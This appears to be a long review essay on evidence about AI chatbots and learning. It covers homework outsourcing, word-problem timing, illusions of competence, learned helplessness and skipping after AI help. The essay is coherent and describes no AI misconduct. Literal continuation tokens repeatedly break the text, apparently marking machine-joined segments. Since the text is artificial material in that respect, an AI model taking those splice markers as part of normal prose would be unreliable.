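Students in the county's top third before AI arrived lost the most on monthly exams, 24% compared with 16% for the bottom third. Memory researchers might expect this because strong students could have produced more of the answers themselves, but these students also had more marks to lose. Among students who had used AI for five months, the loss fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. It also shrank for a fixed group of early users, so students or teachers may be adapting.

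### Word problems and graphs

In the United States, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses a different method to detect AI use indirectly. Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues at the publisher McGraw Hill analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back in seconds. That doesn't work for problems that require students to read a graph and draw on it inside the program. If students were using AI, the records for the two kinds of problem should have diverged after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

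By the third quarter of 2025, high-school students were spending 31% less time on word problems, relative to graph problems, than before ChatGPT. The drop was 27% for college students and 9% for middle-school students, while fifth-graders' time hardly changed. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the researchers suspect that some students who spend only seconds on a problem are pulling the average down. If so, the typical student has changed less than the average suggests.

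A second set of records came from a test that colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Students who took it at home without supervision also sped up on word problems after ChatGPT's release, by about 12%. Supervised students showed no such change, so it is unlikely that students had become faster at word problems in general.

To measure learning, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at randomly assigned questions on placement tests that students took under supervision after a period of practice. Over the same years, the odds of a right answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a student who used to get 80% of such questions right, odds of 4 to 1, would now get about 75%. The estimate, based on 6,698 answers, is imprecise, with a plausible range from a fall of 2% to one of 44%.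 On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

The researchers argue that only AI could push supervised and unsupervised results in opposite directions. That is right about the unsupervised tests, where students can look up the answers, but the supervised decline could have a separate cause. If students entering college had become worse at reading long questions, for instance because the pandemic disrupted their schooling, they would do worse on word problems under supervision while still using AI to do well at home. The researchers also cannot follow one student from practice to test, because the data on study time and the data on learning come from different people. Neither set records whether anyone used a chatbot.

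### Less time, or less learning per hour?

Students in both sets of records finished their work faster, so ready answers may harm learning mainly by shortening study time. Progress depends on how long students study and how much they learn per hour, and AI can change either. A chatbot that explains things well could increase what students learn per hour and still leave them worse off if they stop after twenty minutes. Getting them to study longer would solve that problem, but extra time with the chatbot won't make up for the loss if copying answers also reduces how much they learn per hour.

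Contractor and Reyes designed their experiment to look only at learning per hour. Students had 35 minutes and no other activities to choose from, and both those with AI and those without it worked for about 33 minutes on average. The students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching, and they learned slightly more. This shows that access to full answers needn't reduce what people learn in a given time, at least when they are picking up unfamiliar facts.

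The Chinese records seem consistent with this. AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on their homework did as well on exams as non-users who spent the same time. The AI users got higher homework marks, which suggests that they did use AI for it, and they hadn't been better students beforehand. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that AI didn't make study time less productive for these students.

But most users didn't work like that. After more than five months with AI, 81% were finishing their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any student without it. The researchers classify them as outsourcing their homework. Among users who took between 20 and 45 minutes, those who spent 40 minutes got roughly the same poor exam marks as those who spent 20. If the marks were poor because students spent less time on homework, the extra 20 minutes should have helped. Students probably spent that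 time typing in answers.

The time saved is also too small to account for the losses. Students in the county spend 42 to 44 hours a week in class and on their main homework, and AI saved them two to three of those hours, or 5–6%, yet their exam marks fell by 20%. If every minute of homework were equally useful and AI did nothing except cut homework time by 30%, homework would have to account for two-thirds of students' exam marks to produce that drop, although it takes up less than a fifth of their study time.

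Homework might matter that much if students need to do it to remember their lessons, and research on retrieval gives some reason to think that they learn more from such practice than from the same time spent listening. Strömberg and colleagues agree, and add that a student who outsources weekend homework probably does the same with smaller weekday tasks, which the study's time records don't cover. Either way, the missing hours alone don't explain the result, so students must also have used the remaining hours differently.

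The Turkish experiment found a similar pattern. All the classes had the same 90-minute session, so students with the open chatbot couldn't leave early, yet they still did worse on the exam. Some may have copied answers quickly and then sat idle, which would have reduced their study time. The researchers didn't measure how long students spent thinking about each problem.

Time on homework is therefore a useful sign of whether students are doing the work, but Strömberg and colleagues warn that making outsourcers spend longer might not help them. It could help if other students take longer because a parent is watching. If they take longer because they know how to learn with a chatbot, requiring more time would only make outsourcers copy more slowly.

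A better test is to change how some learners, chosen at random, use the same chatbot and see whether they learn more. Contractor and Reyes list a few such experiments. Requiring secondary-school students to take notes alongside an AI chatbot raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.14 SD, and written advice on how to use AI raised scores by 0.22 SD in an experiment by Gallegos. In another experiment, by Franco and colleagues, written advice persuaded students to paste in fewer questions, but their exam scores didn't improve.

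## Why learners misjudge what an answer taught them

Advice on how to use a chatbot only helps learners who notice that their current way of using it isn't teaching them much, and that is hard to notice. In Roediger and Karpicke's study, the students who reread the material were the most confident and did worst a week later. An adult who has just read an assistant's solution to (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 also has to judge how much they learned when deciding whether to practise more, usually without an unassisted test score.

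### Why a solution in view feels like knowledge

People can't observe how well they have learned something, so they rely on clues. One of the most important is fluency, the ease with which they follow or recall something in the moment. *Self-Regulated Learning* (Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell, 2013), a review of research on how people manage their own studying, concludes that many of us have a faulty picture of how memory works and therefore misjudge and mismanage our learning. Fluency can mislead because it may have causes unrelated to learning, such as having seen the same words a minute ago. In terms of the Bjorks' theory, learners notice retrieval strength and mistake it for storage strength.

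Koriat and Bjork (2005), in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, traced one source of the error to the presence of the answer during study. People see the question and answer together while studying, but on a test they have to produce the answer from the question alone. To predict their score accurately, they would have to ignore the answer in front of them. Koriat and Bjork call the resulting overconfidence foresight bias.

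Researchers showed 20 students 48 pairs of words for five seconds each. After each pair disappeared, the students estimated their chance of recalling the second word when they saw the first. They were then tested on the pairs in this way. Some of the pairs were much easier in one direction. When people hear "kittens" and say the first word that comes to mind, 72% say "cats", but only 2% answer "cats" with "kittens".

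| Type of pair | Students expected to recall | Students recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Easy direction, such as kittens–cats | 78% | 79% |
| Hard direction, such as cats–kittens | 76% | 60% |
| Unrelated words | 37% | 24% |

When both words are on the screen, "cats" and "kittens" look closely connected whichever comes first. On the test, "cats" probably also brings "dogs" to mind, which makes "kittens" harder to recall.

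The students predicted their recall of the easy pairs almost perfectly, so seeing the answer doesn't always make people overconfident. It misleads them when the answer looks obvious once they see it but wouldn't have come to mind from the question alone. Many steps in a worked solution are probably like that. "Rewrite 1/2 as 4/8" looks obvious, but a rusty adult who sees only 7/8 − 1/2 may first think of subtracting the tops and the bottoms. Applying the finding to fractions extrapolates from single words to a method, so the overconfidence could be larger or smaller there.

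Koriat and Bjork compare the bias to the way people overestimate what others will understand. Newton had people tap out the rhythm of a familiar song and guess what share of listeners would recognise it. The tappers guessed about half, but fewer than 3% did. They knew the song and found it hard to imagine not knowing it.

People also fail to allow for forgetting. Koriat, Bjork and two colleagues told one group to expect a test straight away, another a day later and a third a week later. All three predicted about the same score. The one-week group expected to recall more than 50% but recalled less than 20%. So an adult who can follow every line of a solution today is likely to overrate what they will be able to do next week, even if they judge today's understanding correctly.

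### Physics students who learned more and felt they had learned less

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, looked for a similar error in real classes. They randomly divided 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard between two rooms for two lessons, one on forces in balance and one on fluids. For the first lesson, one room got a polished lecture and the other got active teaching, and the rooms swapped methods for the second.

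Both methods used the same handouts, sample problems and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems while the students filled in the answers. In the active lesson, students first tried each problem in small groups with the instructor's help, then got the same full solution. The experiment is unusually relevant to chat assistants because it compared being shown an answer with being shown it after an attempt.

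At the end of each lesson, students rated how much they felt they had learned, then answered twelve multiple-choice questions. They scored 0.46 SD higher after active lessons than after lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. They also said more often after lectures that they wanted all their physics classes taught that way.

Interviews with 17 of the students suggest why. Fifteen found the active lessons disjointed, fourteen described frustration or confusion, and ten worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. All but one found the lecture easier to follow. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively, by which they mostly meant clearly and smoothly, felt they had learned about half a standard deviation more. Once Deslauriers and colleagues controlled for students' ratings of the instructor, the type of lesson made no difference to how much students felt they had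 learned.

This is consistent with an earlier experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues showed students a five-minute talk by either a fluent speaker or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Those who heard the fluent speaker expected to remember more, but both groups remembered the same amount. A chat assistant's explanations are nearly always fluent, so they may also lead students to expect to remember more than they will.

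The physics students who knew more mechanics at the start judged their learning more accurately. This complicates the case for full solutions, because beginners, who gain most from reading solutions, are also the least able to tell whether a particular solution taught them anything.

Students sometimes judge correctly which kind of lesson taught them more. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, used a very similar design with 146 second-year medical students. They scored 0.27 SD higher after active sessions and also felt they had learned more, by 0.56 SD. The medical students had only a minute or two to discuss each multiple-choice question before the instructor explained it, and they had worked in teams during their first year. They probably got stuck less often than the physics students, who spent much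 of the lesson on problems they didn't yet know how to solve. If so, people mistake confusion for poor learning, and active work that goes smoothly can feel productive.

Deslauriers and colleagues also tried telling students about the error. Early in another physics course, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk about fluency and showed the class the results. By the end of the semester, more than 65% of the students said their opinion of active learning had improved. But there was no comparison class without the talk, and the researchers say students often warm to active learning on their own.

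### Does looking something up feel like knowing it?

Learners have to ask a chatbot for an answer, which they don't do in a lecture, and research on search engines suggests that asking for information can add to the illusion of progress. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil, then psychologists at Yale, published nine experiments on this in 2015. Some participants looked up explanations online, such as why golf balls have dimples (an example given in The Psychologist, a British magazine), and others did not. The participants then rated how well they could answer questions in six unrelated areas, such as food.

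The people who had searched rated themselves higher. Reading about golf balls doesn't teach anyone about food, so their higher ratings can't have come from something they had learned. The gap remained when Fisher's team gave both groups the same time and content, and even when the search turned up nothing useful. People who had searched also expected their brains to be more active while they answered the unrelated questions.

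Fisher's group collected people's ratings but not their answers, so these experiments showed higher confidence without showing that it was misplaced. *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy* describes a later experiment in which 166 people did such tasks with and without the internet. They overestimated themselves significantly more when they had the internet.

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found the effect again in four experiments and came closer to explaining it. In the last experiment, some people didn't search but saw a list of search results with short previews before they read the explanations. They became as confident as the people who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh think the preview makes the explanation feel familiar when people read it, which would make this another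 case of misleading fluency.

Fisher's finding has held up better than a separate claim by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, who reported in 2011 that hard questions make people think of computers and search engines. Camerer and colleagues failed to replicate that result, and *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* reports another failed replication. Neither failure counts against Fisher's finding, which is about how people rate their own knowledge.

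Ward (2021) had people answer ten general knowledge questions from memory or with Google. Those who used Google rated their own memory more highly afterwards. In a later experiment, the effect appeared with questions of medium difficulty but not with easy or hard ones. People can see that they didn't know the answer to a hard question, but they may feel that the answer to a medium one was on the tip of their tongue.

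Part of this may be hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew something all along after learning it. In *The Influence of Feeling-of-Knowing on Metacognitive Processes in the Digital Media Environment*, Lew and Flanagin (2024) measured how strongly people felt that they knew answers they couldn't produce. Participants with a stronger feeling rated their memory higher and expected to do better in future. When the assistant supplies the common denominator, our adult relearning fractions can easily think "of course, I knew that", although they would not have written it down themselves.

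These studies mostly measured confidence about general ability, but Fisher, Smiley and Grillo also measured learning in *Information without knowledge*. In five experiments, people studied for a quiz either by searching online or by receiving the same information directly. The searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material. This is a reason to distrust learners' reports about which method worked. It is not an argument against giving people answers, because those who received the information directly learned more.

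### What people believed after using AI

In the Turkish trial, Bastani and colleagues also asked students how much they thought they had learned and how well they thought they had done on the exam. Students who had practised with the open chatbot rated their learning and exam performance no lower than the textbook group rated theirs, although they scored 17% lower. Students who had used the guarded tutor rated their exam performance higher than the textbook group rated its own, though the two groups scored about the same.

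The second result is more surprising because those students couldn't simply copy answers. But they had done far better in practice than the textbook group, and could naturally have taken that as a sign of progress. An assistant that withholds answers can evidently still lead learners to overestimate what they can do alone.

Contractor and Reyes got a different result from their essay experiment in Vermont, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. At the end of the second session, after the unassisted test, students estimated how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. Students who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their score by 25.5 percentage points. Students who had been allowed to use it thought it had raised theirs by 3.0 points, and the measured gain was 3.9.

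So the students who hadn't had AI had the least accurate expectations of it. The AI group's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, though. About 30% of that group never used AI, and for them the right answer was zero. The estimate of 3.9 is also uncertain, and an average can be accurate even when many of the individual guesses aren't. Some students in the other group may have imagined having ChatGPT during the test, which would explain why they expected so much from it.

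Another of their measures avoids most of these problems. Before the first test, students rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10. In the group without AI, the average rose from 1.6 to 4.8 during the session. It rose by almost the same amount in the AI group, so those students didn't feel they had learned more than the others, although they had and then scored 7 points higher on the test.

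Contractor and Reyes also asked for written comments. Of the students who named any effect of AI on learning, 69% named both a helpful and a harmful one. Many said the effect depends on whether students use AI to explain things or to do the work. The researchers concluded the same, but a student who believes this can still misjudge whether they used AI for an explanation or had it do the work.

Professionals can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes cite, experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed they had been about 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, and the trial measured speed rather than learning. Still, the developers were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, even though they had just done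 the work themselves.

### When the error appears

An unassisted test may make students' self-assessments more realistic, but that can't fully explain the difference between Turkey and Vermont. Although the Vermont students made their estimates after a test without AI, AI hadn't inflated their ratings of their own knowledge before the first test either. The Turkish students had also just sat an exam when they judged how it had gone.

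The way students worked may matter more. Most of the Vermont students wrote their own essays, which tends to expose what one doesn't understand, and they got no score while they were learning. The Turkish students solved problems that had right answers, and they got many more right with either chatbot. Students can easily mistake success that depends on help for their own. This explanation fits the laboratory research, but it is a guess, because neither trial varied how students used AI and when they rated themselves.

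The groups also had nothing to compare themselves with. A student who finds an exam hard can't tell whether a different kind of practice would have made it easier, and can't reliably notice a loss of about five marks out of 100.

People are most likely to overrate what they learned from AI when a solution looks obvious in hindsight, when they already half know the material, or when help has made practice go well. The evidence doesn't support the idea that AI always has this effect. Someone who reads an AI explanation of an unfamiliar topic may judge their learning about as well as someone who reads a textbook.

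### Why hiding the answer helps

Foresight bias comes from judging with the answer in view, so the remedy is to judge without it. Nelson and Dunlosky found in the early 1990s that people predict their recall of word pairs far more accurately if they wait a while and then see only the first word. Waiting doesn't help much if both words are shown again. The delay matters too, because straight after studying a pair people still have the answer in mind.

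People judge more accurately whether they know a word pair when they see only the first word, because this resembles the test. To decide whether they know what goes with "cats", they have to try to recall it, and they notice if "dogs" comes up instead. Kelley and Jacoby similarly found that people who had solved an anagram themselves could predict quite well how hard others would find it, but people who saw it with its solution were much less accurate.

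Taking a test also helps people judge what they know. In *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied by manipulations*, Koriat and Bjork (2006) reduced foresight bias by letting people study and take a test before they judged again, and found that the test mattered more than the studying. In one of Ward's experiments, people who wrote down their own answers before consulting Google had less inflated confidence in their memory, and expected to know less on a later test, than those who searched straight away. Writing an answer first separates what the person knew from what they found online. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* quotes the explanation that searching usually obscures how much of an answer came from each.

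For the adult with the fraction problem, this means closing the assistant's solution, doing something else for a while, and then trying (5/6 − 1/4) × 3/5 on paper. They need to think of converting to twelfths, work out 10/12 − 3/12 = 7/12, and multiply by 3/5 to get 21/60, or 7/20. If they can't think of twelfths, they learn that they had only recognised that step when they read the solution. Rereading the earlier solution wouldn't have shown them this, because the equivalent step is printed there.

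Adult learners also have to check the result. Someone who mistakenly subtracts the numerators and denominators separately gets 4/2, multiplies by 3/5 and arrives at 6/5 without feeling stuck. The assistant can check the answer, but if the learner asks for help halfway through, the finished answer again mixes their work with the assistant's. A correct answer this evening doesn't guarantee one next week, so a second attempt a few days later is a better guide to what they learned.

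People can misjudge how well they did even after taking a test. After the final test in Vermont, both groups guessed that they had got about 37% or 38% of the questions right, when the true average was 51%. Their pessimism did them no harm because the experiment was over. But an adult who studies alone and gets one fraction problem wrong might conclude that they can't do fractions, when they have only forgotten how to find a common denominator.

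## Whether ready answers make people give up: the claim of learned helplessness

An adult who gets one fraction problem wrong and decides that they can't do fractions may stop practising. Critics of AI assistants often fear that ready answers will also make people give up, and they call this learned helplessness. Psychologists coined the phrase for something narrower, which they first saw in dogs.

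### Dogs that stopped trying

In the 1960s, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania noticed that dogs given electric shocks in one apparatus often made no effort to escape shocks in another. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, then graduate students there, suspected that the dogs gave up because they had been unable to stop the earlier shocks. They tested this in a 1967 experiment, which they describe in *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976).

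The experiment used three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group lay in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in the yoked group got the same shocks as a partner in the escape group, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group got no shocks at this stage. A day later, all the dogs went into a box where they could end a shock by jumping over a barrier. The dogs from the escape and no-shock groups learned to jump readily, but six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped.

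The escape dogs and the yoked dogs had felt the same shocks, so the difference must have come from control. Maier and Seligman define control by comparing two probabilities. An animal controls an outcome if some response R changes the chance of that outcome O:

P(O given R) ≠ P(O given no R)

An outcome is uncontrollable if, for every response the animal can make, the outcome is equally likely with or without that response. For a yoked dog, a shock was just as likely to end whether or not it pressed the panel. Maier and Seligman thought the dogs learned this and expected it to hold in the box too, so they tried less. The dogs also had trouble noticing when a response worked. About a third of dogs with this history jumped the barrier once and ended the shock, then went back to sitting through it.

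Similar things happen to people. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) gave some college students problems that had no solution. These students later failed to turn off a loud noise, although they only had to move a hand from one side of a box to the other. They also did worse on anagrams. In a related experiment, the letters of all 20 anagrams were scrambled in the same order. Students who had earlier heard a noise they couldn't stop needed about seven correct answers in a row before they saw the pattern, compared with about four for other students.

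Of about 150 dogs given inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, a third behaved normally afterwards instead of becoming passive. The passivity disappeared within two days after a single session of shocks, but lasted at least a week after several sessions. Dogs that had first had shocks they could stop didn't become helpless when they later had shocks they couldn't stop.

### What people blame

The original theory of learned helplessness ignored how people explain their failures. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) revised it in *Learned Helplessness in Humans* to say that these explanations determine how far the helplessness spreads and how long it lasts.

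They sort explanations in three ways. An explanation can be internal (something about me) or external (something that would have defeated anyone), stable or temporary, and global (affecting much of a person's life) or specific to one task. Someone who does badly on the maths half of an exam and thinks "I'm not intelligent" has chosen an internal, stable and global cause, and will expect to fail the verbal half too. Someone who thinks "I'm fed up with maths problems today" won't necessarily expect that. Blaming an unfair maths paper may discourage the person from retaking it, but it shouldn't hurt their self-esteem.

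For an adult relearning fractions, "I've forgotten how to find a common denominator" is a far less damaging explanation for failure than "I'm stupid", because it is specific and easy to fix. Abramson and colleagues call helplessness personal when the adult thinks other people can do fractions but they can't, and universal when the adult thinks nobody can solve the problem.

### Passivity as the default

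When Maier and Seligman returned to the theory in 2016, they thought they had got it backwards. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) explain why in *From helplessness to controllability*. If the yoked dogs had learned that their actions were useless, it was odd that they seemed to forget it within two or three days. And because only the yoked dogs became passive, nobody had asked whether the escape dogs had learned something that protected them.

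Maier's later work with rats suggests that they had. A long series of shocks strongly activates a group of serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which makes a rat passive and fearful. Inescapable shocks no longer have this effect when researchers block those cells, and activating the cells with drugs makes rats passive without any shock. A rat that can stop the shocks by turning a wheel learns that it has control, and circuits at the front of its brain then reduce the activity of the brainstem cells. This learning also changes how the rat's brain responds to later shocks, which would explain why earlier success protected some dogs.

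On this account, passivity is the default reaction to prolonged unpleasant events, and animals learn that they can control them. It is plausible, then, that pupils need to experience their own efforts working, but the evidence comes mostly from experiments that gave male rats painful shocks, and none of these experiments studied school learning.

### Children who fell apart after failing

With Carol Diener, the American psychologist Carol Dweck studied helplessness in 130 fifth-graders by giving them problems they could solve, then problems on which they failed. A questionnaire had already shown which children tended to blame their failures on a lack of effort. Those who didn't were classed as helpless. Both groups did equally well until the first failure. After it, the helpless children said they weren't good enough at the task, and their strategies got worse. The others spent little time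 explaining their failures. They reminded themselves to concentrate, checked what they were doing and kept looking for a solution.

In 1975, Dweck tried two ways of helping twelve children, aged 8 to 13, who were very prone to giving up after failing. Half practised on problems arranged so that they always succeeded. The other half sometimes failed, and the experimenter then told them they should have tried harder. When Dweck later let all the children fail, those who had always succeeded in practice did as badly as before. Those who had learned to put failure down to a lack of effort kept up their performance or improved it.

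An assistant that completes every exercise also gives learners constant success, but they contribute even less to it than Dweck's children did. Her result is a reason to doubt that such practice prepares anyone for getting stuck. It doesn't show that easy success makes confident learners fragile, because all twelve children were already helpless when her study began. Advice to try harder won't help a beginner who has never seen a common denominator. A learner who has been told that effort is the answer, tries harder and fails again has little left to blame except ability.

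### Three experiments on giving up after AI help

The experiments by Liu and colleagues are the most direct evidence on AI and giving up. Besides the two on fractions, they ran a third on reading with the same design, and recruited 1,222 adults in all. People could skip any problem by clicking a button. These are the averages for the three problems that everyone did alone at the end:

| | People compared | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
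|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeat | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The people who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence on skipping is weaker. In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues dropped far more people from the control group than from the AI group, which could have produced some of the difference in skipping. In the repeat, which avoided this problem, that difference shrank to three points, which could easily be chance (p = .24). But with about 290 people in each group, the repeat could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 SD or more, and the one it found was 0.10 SD, so it can't rule out a small effect.

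In the reading experiment, people read two short texts that disagreed, for instance about whether esports are sports, and chose how one author would reply to the other. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. The difference in skipping was significant here, but it rests on few people. The 85 people in the AI group had 255 problems between them and skipped about 20 (8%). Seven people could account for that by skipping every problem. When Liu and colleagues left out the two lowest scorers in the AI group, its skip rate fell to 6%, still well above the control group's 1%.

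Participants could skip questions without losing pay. Everyone got a flat $2.60 or $3.40 for roughly a quarter of an hour, and the instructions stressed that pay didn't depend on right answers. Liu and colleagues see this as an advantage because, they argue, when there is no penalty for a wrong answer, someone who skips has chosen not to engage, whatever their ability. But a person who can't remember how to divide fractions also has a good reason to skip, and for someone paid a fixed sum, skipping is a sensible way to finish sooner. A student with an exam next week has more reason to keep going.

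Giving up can't account for the whole loss either. In the first experiment, the AI group's solve rate was 17 points lower than the control group's. Skipped problems made up 9 of those points, and problems that people attempted and got wrong made up the other 8. The repeat experiment found a smaller gap, split about as evenly.

The two groups' instructions also differed. In the repeat, Liu and colleagues encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time. They encouraged the AI group to use the assistant and told them they were free to ask it for answers. The reading experiment had a similar difference. Some of the control group's persistence may have come from the advice they received. The first experiment didn't include that advice, but it was the one with unequal exclusions.

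### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the repeat, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant:

| Main use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no assistant | | 77% | 7% |

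The loss seems to occur only among those who asked for answers. They also did worse on the final test than on the short test before practice, while those who asked for hints improved slightly. The groups had scored about the same on the first test, so Liu and colleagues suggest that they began with similar skill and motivation.

However, people chose how to use the assistant, and the table shows that those who used it differently also differed in other ways. The 37 people who ignored the assistant scored 12 points higher than the control group. An assistant they hadn't used can't have taught them anything, so they were probably better at fractions or more willing to work, and the three easy problems before practice were too few to reveal it. If keener people avoided asking for answers, those who did ask must have been less keen on average than the control group, which included both people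 who would have asked and people who wouldn't. Liu and colleagues say that this part of their analysis can't establish cause.

### Does an assistant take away control?

While the sidebar was open, people could get the right answer almost every time by asking for it. By Maier and Seligman's definition they had a great deal of control, so the condition that made the dogs helpless was missing. After the sidebar disappeared, people could no longer ask for answers, but they could still calculate them as well as before.

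The case for calling this learned helplessness is stronger if the only response considered is working out the fraction oneself. The assistant supplies the right answer whether or not the learner thinks about the problem, so thinking doesn't change the outcome. Early helplessness theorists expected good outcomes to cause passivity too if they came regardless of behaviour. In one experiment that Maier and Seligman describe, pigeons that had received free food were slower than others to learn to press a treadle for it. Abramson and colleagues cite several later studies in animals and people that support this prediction, and one that doesn't.

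Even so, the comparison is loose. The pigeons got food whatever they did, whereas a learner has to ask for an answer, and the original definition of learned helplessness requires that no response affects the outcome. The revised theory fits even less well because it attributes passivity to prolonged unpleasant events, and getting the right answer quickly is not unpleasant.

People's expectations are also evidence against learned helplessness. Helpless students expect to fail, but in the Turkish school trial, students who had practised with the open chatbot were too optimistic, thinking they had done about as well as those who hadn't. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people how likely they thought they were to succeed, so their experiments can't show whether anyone had come to believe "the assistant can do this and I can't". Anyone who did would fit the description of personal helplessness, even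 though the assistant had never taken control away from them.

The classic condition for learned helplessness, that nothing a person does changes the outcome, is easier to find in unaided practice. A beginner who doesn't know that adding fractions requires a common denominator may work through twelve problems alone and get every one wrong whatever they try, as if the problems were unsolvable. A worked solution could show them that a method exists and that they can carry it out. The good self-esteem results of Engelmann's pupils in Project Follow Through suggest that constant demonstration doesn't have to discourage children.

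### Other reasons people might skip

Liu and colleagues favour two explanations of their own. The first is that people who are used to getting answers in seconds come to expect a fraction problem to take seconds, so two minutes of work feels like a lot. The second is that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do, so they underrate themselves and stop too early.

A simpler possibility is that people expected the assistant to come back. The instructions had warned the AI group that ChatGPT wouldn't be available for some problems, without saying which. Some may have seen little point in struggling with three problems if they might get help with the next one.

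Lost practice is an even simpler explanation. The control group had just worked through eleven or twelve fraction problems, and the AI group had worked through fewer. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared during practice. People who had solved it themselves ten minutes earlier were more likely to remember how, and so less likely to skip it. Lost practice explains the wrong answers as well as the skipping. It explains the reading results less easily, since adults can read without recent practice. But the reading questions all took much the same form, so practice at spotting the right kind of reply could have helped.

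*Learned Industriousness* (Eisenberger, 1992) offers an explanation that predicts longer-lasting effects. It proposes that when hard work regularly leads to reward, the feeling of effort itself becomes rewarding, or at least less unpleasant, as happens with any signal that reliably comes before something good. Since effort feels similar in different tasks, a person who has learned to tolerate it in one should also work harder in others. *Training Willpower*, a review of research on mental effort, describes this as a learned expectation that strain will lead to a large reward.

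The earliest evidence came from rats and children, who persisted longer at a task if they had previously been rewarded for a hard task rather than an easy one. According to *The pleasure of effort*, people in recent experiments also became more willing to make an effort later after being rewarded for how hard their hearts worked during memory tasks, regardless of their scores.

An open chatbot lets a learner succeed with almost no effort. If Eisenberger is right, weeks of this would teach the learner that effort doesn't matter. His theory supports giving learners tasks that are hard but that they can finish. It doesn't support leaving beginners alone with problems they can't solve, because effort that always ends in failure isn't rewarded either.

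All these explanations predict that people who have just lost an assistant will skip more problems. They differ in what else should happen:

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| Learned helplessness | People expect to fail before they start, and don't quickly raise their expectations when a method works. Earlier success without help protects them. |
| Expecting help to return | Skipping falls as soon as people know for certain that the assistant is gone for good. |
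| Contrast in effort | Skipping is highest just after the assistant disappears and fades over the next few problems. Any very fast help, such as a calculator, has the same effect. |
| Underrating oneself | Showing people how well they can do alone removes the effect, without any further practice. |
| Lost practice | The gap stays within the practised material. Giving people the same practice afterwards closes it. |
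| Learned industriousness | The gap appears on unrelated hard tasks, grows over weeks of use and outlasts it. Rewarding effort makes people more persistent than those who never had an assistant. |

Liu and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish between most of these explanations, because each tested people on the same kind of problem they had practised. If people who had used GPT-5 for fractions had then given up sooner on a reading task, lost practice could not have been the reason. For now, lost practice is the simplest explanation of the fraction results, and a contrast in effort may explain some of the skipping in the reading experiment. Neither explanation would show that AI had changed people's character in 15 minutes.

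### What a longer test would need

To find out whether people become less persistent over time, researchers would have to give some people an assistant for several weeks, then measure everyone's persistence at least a week later. The effect of a contrast in effort should have worn off by then. If the groups still differed on unrelated tasks, that would be much better evidence for Eisenberger's theory or for lasting helplessness.

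The test of persistence should therefore include a task the assistant never helped with. Kuhlman, Eisenberger and Cotterell (1992), in *Effects of social values, effort training, and goal structure on task persistence*, had college students solve either easy or difficult problems in mathematics and perception, then measured how long they kept at a difficult anagram. The same design would work after a month of practising fractions. A useful comparison group would be people who practise alone on very easy problems. They would succeed about as often as people with an assistant, and with about as little effort, so if they also gave up sooner, the cause would be easy success rather than AI.

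A study of AI tutors could also use a yoked group, as Seligman and Maier did. One group could ask for a solution whenever they liked. Each person in the yoked group would get the same solutions at the same times as a partner in the first group, whether they wanted them or not. Helplessness theory predicts that the yoked group would be more passive, because they had no say in when help came. If both groups gave up equally often, control over the tutor wouldn't be what mattered.

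Researchers would also have to give people a reason not to skip problems, by paying for right answers or by using a course in which marks count. They would need to encourage all the groups equally to work carefully, and ask people before each problem how likely they were to solve it. To detect a difference in skipping as small as the 0.10 SD in the repeat, they would need about 1,570 people in each group by the usual statistical standards.

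Some participants would drop out over the weeks, probably most often those who lose heart. If discouraged participants quit the assistant group more often than the other groups, the people left at the end would look more persistent than the group really was. The experiment therefore has to include dropouts in its results.

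## Tutors built to hold answers back: what trials have found

If ready answers harm learning mostly because students skip practice, a tutor that makes them practise should prevent the harm. In the Turkish school trial, students who used the guarded tutor matched those who practised from books on the exam, while students who used the open chatbot scored lower. Matching books is a modest result, though, and developers of guarded tutors hope for more.

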